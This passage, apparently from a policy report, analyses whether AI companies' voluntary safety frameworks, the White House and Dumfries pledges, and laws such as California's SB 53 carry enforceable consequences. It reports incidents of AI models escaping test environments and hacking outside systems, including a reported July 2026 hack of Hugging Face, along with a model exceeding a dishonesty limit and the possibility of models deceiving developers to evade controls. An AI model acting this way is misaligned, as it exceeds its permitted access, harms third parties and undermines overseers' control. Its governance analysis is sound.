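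xAI's release of Grok Code Fast 1 shows how little a framework may offer once a company has gone ahead. The company had set a maximum dishonesty rate for deployment, and the model exceeded it. The limit told xAI which models to hold back, but it gave nobody a task to perform after xAI had released one that failed.

### Reporting channels and board review

The closest these documents come to an "or else" is a clause on noncompliance. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, staff could anonymously report possible breaches to the Responsible Scaling Officer. The company would investigate and, if it substantiated a report, take "appropriate and proportional corrective action". OpenAI uses the same phrase in its Preparedness Framework.

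This clause meets two of Crawford and Ostrom's three requirements for an "or else". A substantiated breach creates a duty for the company to act, and someone is responsible for investigating reports. The clause is weaker on the third requirement, that the consequence be settled in advance, because "corrective action" could mean dismissing an employee or rewriting a checklist, and the company decides which is proportional.

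The clause is also much more effective against employees than against the company. An engineer who skipped a required test could face discipline. But if senior executives decided to skip the test, the company would have to investigate and correct itself.

Anthropic also promised to protect people who reported breaches from retaliation, and to provide a way of taking reports about the officer's own conduct to the board. These promises do not punish a breach of the testing rules, but they make it more likely that someone will reveal one. The monitoring part of Ostrom's game can be adapted to show why. Suppose an employee knows of a breach and would get no reward for reporting it. Reporting takes effort worth *E*, and the employee expects retaliation costing *L* with probability *q*. If δ<sub>m</sub> is the value the employee places on doing their duty, they report only if

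δ<sub>m</sub> > *E* + *qL*.

Anonymity and a ban on retaliation both reduce *q*. Neither helps much if employees expect managers to ignore their reports, because reporting then seems pointless and δ<sub>m</sub> is likely to fall. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball cites a New York Times report that concerns among OpenAI staff about model cybersecurity went unheeded months before the 2026 hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Those concerns may not have been about a breach of the Preparedness Framework, but a complaint about a breach could also go unheeded.

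OpenAI's board has a more direct power because it can reverse decisions by the company's leadership. This resembles Crawford and Ostrom's example of a senator whose out-of-order move has no effect. But the senator's move fails because it broke a rule, whereas the board may reverse a decision that fully complied with the framework or leave a noncompliant one in place. The power is therefore a form of supervision that no breach automatically triggers.

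Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a stronger candidate for outside enforcer because it is separate from management and can elect directors. Replacing directors after a serious breach would penalize the people in charge. But the Trust's power over the board comes from Anthropic's corporate charter and does not depend on a breach of the safety policy, so the policy's readers cannot know whether the Trust would use that power to respond to one.

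The Seoul commitments mostly rely on each signatory to organise its own accountability. Under paragraph VI, signatories must follow the other commitments, partly by setting up internal governance and assigning roles and resources. Under paragraph VII, they must be publicly transparent about how they are carrying out the commitments, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. Each signatory judges for itself whether the exception applies. Under paragraph VIII, signatories are to explain how outsiders are involved, "if at all", so a company could comply by saying that no outsiders are involved.

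| Device | Who monitors | Who can impose a consequence | Independence from the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noncompliance reports at Anthropic | Staff and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Anthropic | None |
| Ban on retaliation at Anthropic | Nobody specified | Anthropic (implied) | None |
| Yearly outside review at Anthropic | An outside reviewer | Nobody | The reviewer is external, but Anthropic commissions the review |
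| Noncompliance reports at OpenAI | Staff | OpenAI | None |
| Board review at OpenAI | The board's Safety and Security Committee | The board, by reversing a decision | Some independence from management, none from the company |
| Seoul accountability commitments | Whoever each signatory appoints | Nobody | None |
| Seoul transparency commitments | Anyone who reads what a signatory publishes | Nobody | Readers are independent but depend on the signatory's disclosures |

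Every mechanism in the voluntary documents that attaches a consequence to a breach leaves it to the company or its board to impose. Where a mechanism has an independent monitor, nobody has the power to punish a breach.

Rost uses the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability, which has three conditions: outsiders can observe the actor's conduct, a competent body can require the actor to justify it, and that body can impose consequences. The Seoul transparency commitments partly meet the first condition. They do not oblige a company to answer questions from anyone, so the process stops before a penalty could be considered. Rost describes voluntary laboratory commitments as the weakest institutional design of the six arrangements, but includes them because in practice they govern the most capable AI systems.

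### The White House Joint Commitment

On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a new pledge at the White House, as did President Donald Trump. Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had also made the White House commitments of 2023. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) calls the two-page document the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, while Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* gives its title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

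The text states that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". As with a similar phrase in OpenAI's framework, "is responsible for" counts here as "must" but sets no minimum standard. The sentence also doesn't make any company responsible for what the other five do.

The table combines the wording Tom's Hardware quoted with Mascellino's account. The deadlines, which the companies and the White House's AI task force agreed on later, come from LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

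| Point | What must happen | Who checks it | Deadline | Or else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment | An internal team | January 31, 2027 | None |
| Internal team | The team confirms that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds | The board committee | December 31, 2026 | None |
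| External audit | An independent auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work | The board committee | December 31, 2026 | None |
| Board committee | Independent directors receive the reports and make sure that the company fixes problems | Nobody | January 31, 2027 | None |

The pledge's most checkable promise is in the point on internal controls, but its grammar is ambiguous. Each company is to implement robust controls to monitor its models and "to ensure that its models do not hack" or get into technical systems in ways nobody intended. If "to ensure" states the purpose of the controls, the duty is only to have robust controls, and a company whose model broke into someone's computers could reply that its controls were robust but had failed. Mascellino paraphrases the words as a separate duty to ensure that models do not hack. On that reading, the break-in itself would be a breach,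 and the victim could establish it without the company's help.

The choice of reading matters because three of the six signatories had recently disclosed incidents of this kind. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had reported tests in which models got beyond their intended environment. If the pledge had already been in force and the stricter reading applied, all three might have breached it.

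The Joint Commitment does much better than the Seoul text on monitoring because it assigns the checking to internal staff, an outside auditor and a board committee. That meets one of Crawford and Ostrom's requirements for an "or else". But the auditor reports to the board committee, which is part of the company, and the four points do not require anyone to publish the findings. If the findings stay with the board, they can embarrass executives in front of directors, but not in front of customers or the public.

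The committee's duty to ensure that the company fixes problems isn't a sanction either. If an auditor finds that a filter doesn't work, the company must repair it, and the required repair is the same whether the company had ignored the fault for a year or discovered it that morning.

Trump called the agreement "morally binding" in remarks to reporters, which is close to Crawford and Ostrom's idea of a norm. Duball reports that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism. Trump did say that when people don't use frontier models for good, "I believe we are going to nab them", and he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA. That threat concerns people who misuse AI and does not cover a signatory that fails to hire an auditor.

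Trump also defended self-policing by arguing that complexity makes it very hard for an outsider to "get into these models." But the pledge he had just signed calls for an independent outsider to assess each company's controls. That audit is worth little unless outsiders can do it competently, and if they can, the models' complexity is a weak reason for leaving enforcement to the companies.

The deadlines make the pledge more precise. An outsider should be able to check easily on January 1, 2027, whether each company has appointed an evaluator. Companies are to set up the teams that check the controls a month before the controls themselves are due, which is sensible if those teams help design them. LaCasse calls the deadlines binding but adds that nobody knows what repercussions, if any, a company would face for missing one. Without repercussions, "binding" adds nothing to the coding, because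 the pledge already had a deontic.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the pledge "a start", and the companies acknowledge in the text that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the pledge as a path towards a standard for self-regulation. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. The coding supports a narrower criticism: the companies have described in some detail who will look for failures, but have not agreed on any consequences for a company that never looks.

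### The Dumfries House Principles

The ten Dumfries House Principles, published on December 4, 2026, have even fewer of the parts of a rule. They came out of confidential talks run by the Ditchley Foundation, a British organisation that hosts discussions of international affairs, after King Charles III brought AI leaders together at Dumfries House in Scotland in September. According to The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026), the principles call for AI to serve people and the environment, for its benefits to be shared fairly, and for humans to remain responsible for the most consequential decisions.

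It is unclear whom the principles bind. LaCasse, citing the BBC, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft among the signatories. The Ditchley Foundation, which published the principles, refers instead to participants from those companies and Amazon who contributed to developing them (*Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI*, 2026), and contributors have not necessarily promised to follow the text. Sir John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, said in the announcement that putting the principles into practice would mean being clear about who is accountable at each stage of an AI system's life.

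The actions are equally hard to check. LaCasse reports a principle that developers will build models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design". The principle has no test for safety or honesty, so an outsider would struggle to show that a company had designed a model without them, even though "will" looks like a strong deontic.

The principles contain no "or else". According to the Ditchley Foundation, the aim "is not to prescribe a regulatory system" but to frame values and limits "against which we might judge our choices", so the same "we" makes the choices and judges them. Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) confirms that the principles carry no penalties, but suggests that critics could later quote them back at the companies.

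That use is modest, but it has some value. In the announcement, George Osborne of OpenAI said that the people building AI have a responsibility to ensure that "safety sets the pace of progress". His sentence names an actor and a duty more plainly than much of the surrounding text, and a journalist could remind OpenAI of it the next time it rushed a test.

The Joint Commitment is much closer to an enforceable rule than the Dumfries House Principles are. It has named signatories, specific tasks, dates, and people to check the tasks. The Principles have none of these in a form that an outsider could use. However, the two texts get the same coding on the last component of the grammar, because neither sets a penalty for a breach.

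### Whether lost reputation is an "or else"

All these codings assume that a coder can tell whether a statement has an "or else". Schlüter and Theesfeld (2008), in *The Grammar of Institutions*, argue that this is much harder than Crawford and Ostrom suggest. Except for routine behaviour, they write, we can always assume that some "or else" is present. A developer that broke its framework might lose its reputation, its customers or its safety researchers. If such losses count as an "or else", the Seoul stop pledge and the Joint Commitment are weakly sanctioned rules, and norms and rules differ only in degree.

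They also argue against the distinction on the grounds that people who follow formal rules often don't know the penalty, and comply because they would feel guilty or embarrassed if they didn't. An engineer might run every test in a safety framework without wondering what would happen otherwise, and so feel no difference between a norm and a rule.

Informal consequences can be serious. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team working on the control of superhuman AI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Customers can also leave. Rost describes how several US jurisdictions restricted or withdrew software that predicts whether offenders will commit new crimes, after criticism of such tools, even though developers had no structured forum where they had to answer for errors.

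Ostrom replied to her students that a rule's consequence is one that would not occur unless the rule was in place and enforced. That test settles some of these cases. After the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI faced a class-action lawsuit alleging a breach of a computer-fraud law. The plaintiffs could have made that claim even if OpenAI had never published a framework, so the lawsuit is not a penalty for breaking one. The test is harder to apply to reputation. Nobody could have accused xAI of exceeding its own dishonesty limit if xAI had not published the limit, so that embarrassment did depend on the rule.

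Loss of reputation fails all three of Crawford and Ostrom's requirements, however much it may hurt a company. Nobody decides collectively and in advance that a company will lose customers if it breaks its framework. A breach also doesn't change what customers or employees are allowed to do, since most of them could already leave for any reason. And the people who notice breaches, such as the volunteers and journalists who caught xAI, usually have no duty to look for them.

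A company could turn the loss of customers into an "or else" that meets the same requirements. Suppose a bank has signed a three-year contract for an AI model and can't normally leave early. The contract could let the bank cancel without charge if an independent auditor found that the developer had released a model in breach of its safety framework. The parties would have agreed the consequence in advance, the breach would give the bank a permission it didn't have before, and the auditor would be responsible for checking. The bank could also enforce the clause in court.

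Schlüter and Theesfeld are still right that the type of a statement is a poor measure of how much pressure it puts on people. A small fine that nobody collects formally counts as an "or else", but a company might fear a week of bad headlines far more. Their proposal to rank sanctions by seriousness would capture this difference, but coders would have to estimate how much each company cares about its reputation, which they cannot read from the text. This report therefore keeps Crawford and Ostrom's requirements and treats informal pressure separately.

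One weakness of informal pressure as a substitute for a sanction is that it doesn't necessarily grow with the temptation to cheat. In Ostrom's game, pride and guilt restrain a player only while they outweigh the gain from cheating. The commercial value of releasing a powerful model before rivals could increase many times over while executives' embarrassment at breaking a promise stayed about the same.

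It also falls hardest on companies that write clear promises and admit to breaking them. Anthropic's late evaluations counted as a lapse only because its first policy set a fixed testing interval, and the company published the lapse itself. If it had promised to test "as appropriate", it would have had no lapse to report. A developer that worries mainly about its reputation therefore has a reason to write vaguely, and an audit that only the board sees does little to change that. Publishing whether each auditor found the controls working would help, because even a company with a vague framework would then have a result to explain.

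## When law penalises a company for breaking its own framework

A government can supply the "or else" that companies leave out by requiring each developer to publish a framework and fining any developer that breaks its own. The government doesn't have to write any safety rules itself. In the shared kitchen, a landlord could let each office write its own notice about the microwave, then fine any office that ignores what it wrote. As before, codings not credited to a published source are original to this report.

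### What California penalises

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) covers "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The heaviest duties apply to "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

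| Duty | Who owes it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Write, implement, comply with and publish a safety framework | Large developers | At all times |
| Publish a transparency report on a new model | All frontier developers (large ones must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments) | By the time of release |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its management | All frontier developers | At all times |
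| Make no such statement about following the framework | Large developers | At all times |
| Report a critical safety incident to the state | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery |
| Send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of models | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets |

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

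Every duty in the table uses "shall" or "shall not". A large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The same penalty applies if it doesn't publish or send a required document, makes a banned false statement, or fails to report an incident. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty, so a customer or watchdog that spots a breach can only complain.

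The penalty clause applies only to large developers. A company with less revenue must still report incidents and avoid false statements, but the Act sets no penalty for failing to do so. In institutional grammar, the same requirement is therefore a rule for OpenAI and a norm for a smaller company.

SB 53 clearly meets two of Crawford and Ostrom's requirements for an "or else". The legislature set the consequence in advance, and a breach gives the Attorney General a power to sue that did not exist before. The monitoring requirement is harder to satisfy because, although the state's Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports, nobody has the specific job of checking whether companies follow their frameworks.

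The Act relies partly on employees instead. It bars developers from retaliating against staff who manage the risk of critical incidents and report violations to the Attorney General. If such an employee shows that reporting contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have imposed the punishment even without the report. This makes retaliation riskier for the company, which should make employees less afraid to report.

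The size of the fine is another weakness. If a company gains *g* by breaking its framework and expects to pay a fine *F* with probability *p*, the fine alone deters it only if *pF* > *g*. Even if punishment were certain, a $1 million fine would not deter a breach worth $2 million. Gallagher notes that Anthropic's annualised revenue was reportedly approaching $20 billion in early 2026, at which rate it would earn $1 million in about 26 minutes. However, the Act doesn't define what counts as a single violation, so a court could impose much more by counting each day or each broken clause separately.

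A precise legal trigger can also exclude a serious incident. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of an internal test and hacked Hugging Face. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California found the incident did not meet the reporting threshold. Most of the law's categories of critical safety incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

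OpenAI, which had opposed the bill, asked California in August to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants developers to monitor such models for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. That trigger would fit the Hugging Face hack much better, because it doesn't depend on anyone being hurt.

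### How Europe and New York differ

The EU AI Act places duties directly on companies that provide "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". It presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of California's threshold. These companies must evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

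The details are in a voluntary Code of Practice. Under its Safety and Security chapter, signatories write a framework, give it to the European Commission's AI Office and put it into practice. METR has written a template based mainly on that chapter. A company using the template defines risk tiers by what a model can do and decides whether each risk is acceptable. If a risk is not acceptable, the company applies safeguards and reassesses the risk.

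A company breaks California's law by breaking its own framework, whereas it breaks EU law by failing to meet the duties in the Act. Following the Code is one way to show that it meets those duties. A signatory that ignored its framework would lose its most convenient evidence of compliance, but the Commission would still have to show a breach of the Act. A company that followed a weak framework could also be in breach. The wording of a company's promises therefore matters less in the EU than in California.

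The Commission can also demand documents, conduct its own evaluation of a model, and require the company to reduce the model's risks or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, 3% would be $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum penalty for one violation.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is much closer to California's law. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), the two laws have the same computing and revenue thresholds and nearly identical definitions of catastrophic risk. Under the RAISE Act, large developers must register with the state and publish a framework, and Gallagher writes that they must also follow it. They must report incidents within 72 hours.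 Both states exempt incident reports from their public records laws, so outsiders may learn little about a breach from the reports.

| | California | European Union | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | Duties from August 2, 2025, and fines from August 2, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Revenue above which a framework is required | $500 million | None | $500 million |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
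| Enforcer | Attorney General | European Commission | Attorney General |

Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports the New York fines and says that a similar Illinois law, SB 315, also starts in 2027.

Congress could override all three state laws, and SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. In March 2026, the White House recommended that Congress pre-empt state AI laws but, as Gallagher notes, proposed no federal requirement for safety frameworks. Anthropic has argued that Congress should leave state law alone unless it enacts a rigorous federal regime.

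Congress doesn't appear to have acted on the recommendation by early December. New York was still preparing to enforce its law in mid-November, when its Attorney General announced a dedicated AI unit (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

### Why a vague framework is hard to break

California's approach has an obvious attraction, because one sentence in a statute attaches a penalty to every promise in a company's framework. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, described the limit of this approach in Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*: "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are." His point can be set out as an argument:

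1. The law penalises a company for failing to comply with its own framework.
2. Each duty in the framework therefore gains an "or else".
3. A company fails to comply with a clause only if it does something that the clause rules out.
4. A clause that says "may" rules out nothing. If a clause applies only when the company judges that a risk is unacceptable, the company breaks it only by acting against its own judgement.
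5. The penalty therefore mostly reaches clauses that were already definite.
6. Each definite clause that a company adds creates another way to be fined, and each one it leaves out removes a way.

The fourth step is too strong for some discretion clauses. Under OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, if a model's remaining risks "exceed acceptable risk levels", the model "is not deployed" without further safeguards. On the six-part test, this clause has a named actor, a mandatory deontic (an implied "must not") and an observable action, the release. California has now added a consequence imposed by someone else. But OpenAI still decides what is acceptable, so the trigger is no easier to verify than before.

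However, OpenAI also says that it documents why it considers a model's risks acceptable. If the Attorney General sued and OpenAI had no such document, the state would have good evidence of a breach without having to prove that the model was dangerous. A duty to record a judgement can be enforceable even when the judgement itself is not. If the recorded justification were absurd, a court might also infer that nobody had really made the judgement.

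Courts can give vague words a settled meaning over time, as they did with the US Sherman Antitrust Act. But judges can only interpret the words a company has written. They can decide what "acceptable" means in OpenAI's framework, but they can't turn a "may" into a duty just because that would be a good idea.

Companies could have reasons to resist the incentive described in the sixth step, since a definite framework may reassure customers, staff and legislators. But SB 53 does not reward a company for writing one, and making more promises exposes a company to greater losses in court.

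### What keeps a framework from being empty

SB 53 limits vague drafting by listing ten topics that every framework must address. They include thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, review before release or extensive internal use, assessment by third parties, the security of unreleased weights, and internal governance. A large developer could be fined solely for publishing a framework that omits one of them.

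But the company only has to describe how it "approaches" each topic. On outside assessment, for example, OpenAI writes that it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts". This addresses the topic without obliging OpenAI to consult anyone. The Attorney General could argue that this wording is too thin to count as a description, and the Act's requirement that courts interpret it liberally, in line with its purposes, would help a little. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a guide to putting SB 53 into practice, lists the level of detail frameworks should have as one of the design choices California still faces.

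A regulator could also demand more than a company offered, but California has given its agencies little power to do so. The Department of Technology must each year recommend updates to definitions such as "frontier model", but it cannot order a company to replace "may" with "must". *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, adds that the Act gives officials no emergency powers if they learn that a catastrophe is imminent.

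The European Commission's powers are much stronger, because it can require safeguards that a company never promised. New York may move in the same direction. Governor Kathy Hochul said in September the state could require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). A company could not weaken such a duty by rewriting its own framework.

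Gallagher reports that the policy analyst Dean Ball has argued that the lack of detailed requirements in California's lighter law may be a strength, because the technology is changing too quickly for legislators to define the best standards. That is a good reason to keep benchmark scores out of a statute, but a weaker reason to let companies leave out who decides, by when, and what must follow. A legislature could require those parts in every threshold clause and still let each company choose the threshold.

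The ban on false statements is the most useful check on vague drafting because large developers must also publish a transparency report at each release. The report must summarise their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A company that writes in its framework that it "may" consult outside evaluators does not break the framework by consulting none, but its report must disclose that it consulted none, and it could be fined for implying otherwise.

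This ban also covers the voluntary documents, because it applies to any materially false or misleading statement about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever it appears. If a company skips a test, "We test every model before release" is false, but "we will test every model" was not necessarily false when written. Statements in the plain present tense, which the original grammar classes as mere strategies, may therefore be the easiest to challenge as false.

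The main weakness is an exception for statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A company could rely on this exception if it misread an ambiguous clause in its own framework and reported that it had complied. Greater ambiguity makes the misreading easier to defend as reasonable.

### Which promises became legally binding

Anthropic and OpenAI have both written documents to satisfy SB 53 that are separate from their voluntary frameworks. Which document a promise appears in therefore matters as much as how it is worded, because the law's penalty may never apply to a promise made only in the voluntary framework.

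OpenAI designates its Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under the California law. It also uses the document as a public summary of its framework under the EU Code. The table compares several promises in that document with those in OpenAI's voluntary Preparedness Framework.

| Promise | Frontier Governance Framework | Preparedness Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold a model until its safeguards are sufficient | Yes, if the remaining risk is unacceptable | Yes, if the model is High or Critical |
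| Halt development of a Critical model until OpenAI has specified safeguards | No | Yes |
| Apply safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of a model rated High in cybersecurity | No | Yes, though OpenAI disputes when this applies |
| Publicly acknowledge lowering safeguards in response to a rival | No | Yes |
| Assess the risk of losing control of a model | Yes, with mostly exploratory tiers | Only in part, through AI self-improvement |

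The legal document also covers harmful manipulation and loss of control, but it leaves out the promise to halt development. OpenAI writes only that a model "may be approved for continued development" if its risks are acceptable. This wording does not forbid continued development when the risks are unacceptable.

The top cybersecurity tier in the legal document closely follows the wording of the Critical threshold in the voluntary one, so a model could meet both descriptions while only the voluntary document required a halt. Legal force also doesn't make the shared wording easier to apply. For example, a model must exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" to qualify, and after the Hugging Face hack, Johnston acknowledged that it was unclear whether the exploits in that attack were severe enough (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*).

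Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that Anthropic described its Frontier Compliance Framework on December 19, 2025, less than two weeks before SB 53 took effect. Anthropic said the framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI and loss of control. It contains risk tiers and describes how the company approaches mitigations, model weight security and incidents. Anthropic said its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain "our voluntary safety policy".

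Gallagher criticises the compliance framework as much thinner than the voluntary policy, with no binding mitigations attached to its tiers. She argues that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed the framework, because it was designed to be easy to pass. The Roadmap, the system of external review and the commitments related to competitors are all in the voluntary policy.

A less cynical explanation for keeping two documents is that the voluntary policies contain goals, recommendations for other companies, and experiments that might fail. If every sentence carried a possible fine, lawyers would probably remove many of them, and readers would lose useful information. But this cannot justify leaving a promise out of the enforceable document when the company describes it elsewhere as firm. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said the bill would make companies answerable for the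 commitments in their frameworks, but keeping a separate document lets a company decide which commitments those are.

It is not certain that SB 53 lets a company choose which of its documents counts as its framework. The Act defines a frontier AI framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". The Preparedness Framework and the Responsible Scaling Policy both seem to fit that definition, and the Act contains no explicit right to choose among several documents. However, the duty to comply applies to "a" framework that covers all ten topics, which suggests a single document. If a court instead counted every document that fits the definition, companies would gain much less by keeping their strongest promises in a separate text.

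### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The first public test of the duty to follow a framework came in February 2026, about a month after SB 53 took effect, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI broke the law by releasing the model without the safeguards against misalignment that its Preparedness Framework requires at the High level in cybersecurity.

OpenAI answered that the ambiguous clause covered only models with long-range autonomy, and said it had tried to clarify this in the model's system card. In *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), a spokesperson said the model had not shown such autonomy in proxy evaluations and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already led benchmarks of autonomous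 work, and that OpenAI should have clarified an unclear rule before the release.

The table shows what the Attorney General would probably have had to prove about the clause.

| Point to prove | Evidence for the state | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model was High in cybersecurity | OpenAI treated it as High | OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold |
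| The duty did not depend on autonomy | Autonomy appears in the explanation of the risk, not in the list of safeguards | The explanation describes the two as occurring "in conjunction" |
| OpenAI used the model internally on a large scale | Internal records | Outsiders cannot see them |
| The safeguards were inadequate | OpenAI acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the standard | Appearing to fall short is not the same as falling short |

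The state would also have had to show that the Preparedness Framework was the document OpenAI had to follow. This would have been easier to show in February than now, because OpenAI did not publish its Frontier Governance Framework until May. In its public answer, the company defended its reading of the clause and did not dispute that it was binding.

SB 53 has no rule on who benefits when a framework is ambiguous. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, which would favour the state. But they also tend to interpret penalties narrowly, which would favour OpenAI. If courts took the second approach, a company could avoid a fine because it had drafted a duty unclearly.

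A claim about false statements would have faced a different problem. OpenAI wrote in the system card's introduction that it was "activating the associated safeguards" for a High model, which, read alone, could mislead someone who thought these included the misalignment safeguards. But OpenAI explained its narrower interpretation later in the card, so it is hard to argue that the company was hiding it.

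The state does not appear to have brought a case over the release. The Attorney General's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the law but could not confirm or deny any investigation, so outsiders can't tell whether officials accepted OpenAI's interpretation, are still examining it, or never looked into it.

The argument returned in July, when OpenAI's models reportedly operated independently for days during the Hugging Face hack. Johnston argued that the models clearly had long-range autonomy, so OpenAI's February defence could no longer explain any missing safeguards. By then, OpenAI had published its separate legal document. Nolan, who in February had described the commitments at issue as legally binding under California law, now described the Preparedness Framework as a voluntary commitment and not a legal requirement. If the later description is right, OpenAI could have broken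 the same clause in July without facing the same penalty.

### Risk tiers missing from three releases

In September, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the newer document instead. According to Forlini, OpenAI had not assigned any of its legal framework's risk tiers in the system cards for three releases: a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July, and GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI had rated the models under the Preparedness Framework, but that document has no separate category for loss of control. OpenAI said it was confident that it complied with SB 53.

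The wording complicates the accusation. OpenAI writes that it reviews the tiers for each category of risk when it decides whether to accept a model's remaining risk. It also writes that it documents its assessment results in a report and publishes "details of these assessments" in system cards or elsewhere. OpenAI doesn't expressly promise to publish a tier in any of these statements, and the document doesn't define tiers for harmful manipulation.

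The complaint is stronger for loss of control. OpenAI writes that it "currently" estimates the severity and probability of harm from that risk, and SB 53 separately requires it to publish a summary of its assessments and their results. If OpenAI made the assessment, the summary should be in its transparency reports, and if it did not, it departed from a practice its own framework describes. The company could answer that its tests of AI self-improvement covered part of the risk, but the document lists self-improvement as only one of the causes.

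This case would also be easier to prove than the one over GPT-5.3-Codex. The Attorney General could start by reading what OpenAI published with each model, without first establishing how widely staff had used it or how autonomous it was. If each release counted as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $3 million.

### Deceptive statements and the FTC

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can also hold companies to their word. Federal law bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Under the agency's long-standing policy, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The agency doesn't have to prove that the company intended to deceive.

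The FTC can apply this power to a voluntary framework without any AI statute, and whether or not state AI laws survive pre-emption. But a broken promise isn't automatically deceptive. The FTC would have to show that customers were likely to be misled, and that safety claims affected whether they bought or used the product. A bank choosing a model for sensitive work might well rely on a claim about security, but it would be harder to show that someone using a chatbot to plan a holiday relied on a clause about halting development.

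The agency typically first obtains an order telling a company to stop the deceptive practice, and the company risks large fines if it disobeys. Facebook, now Meta, agreed to such an order in 2012 after the FTC accused it of breaking privacy promises to its users. In 2019, it agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated the order. In the grammar, this two-stage penalty is a nested "or else", like the organic farming example in which a certifier can be penalised for failing to punish a farmer.

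In October 2026, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. The agency asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It then demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). A subpoena is a demand for evidence and does not mean the agency has found a violation.

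The FTC could still use subpoenas to fill the largest gap in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, because it could obtain records that outsiders cannot see. From those records it could learn when staff first suspected that a model had crossed a threshold, which safeguards were running, and whether executives knew that a public statement was wrong. It could then test a clause whose trigger only the company had been able to check.

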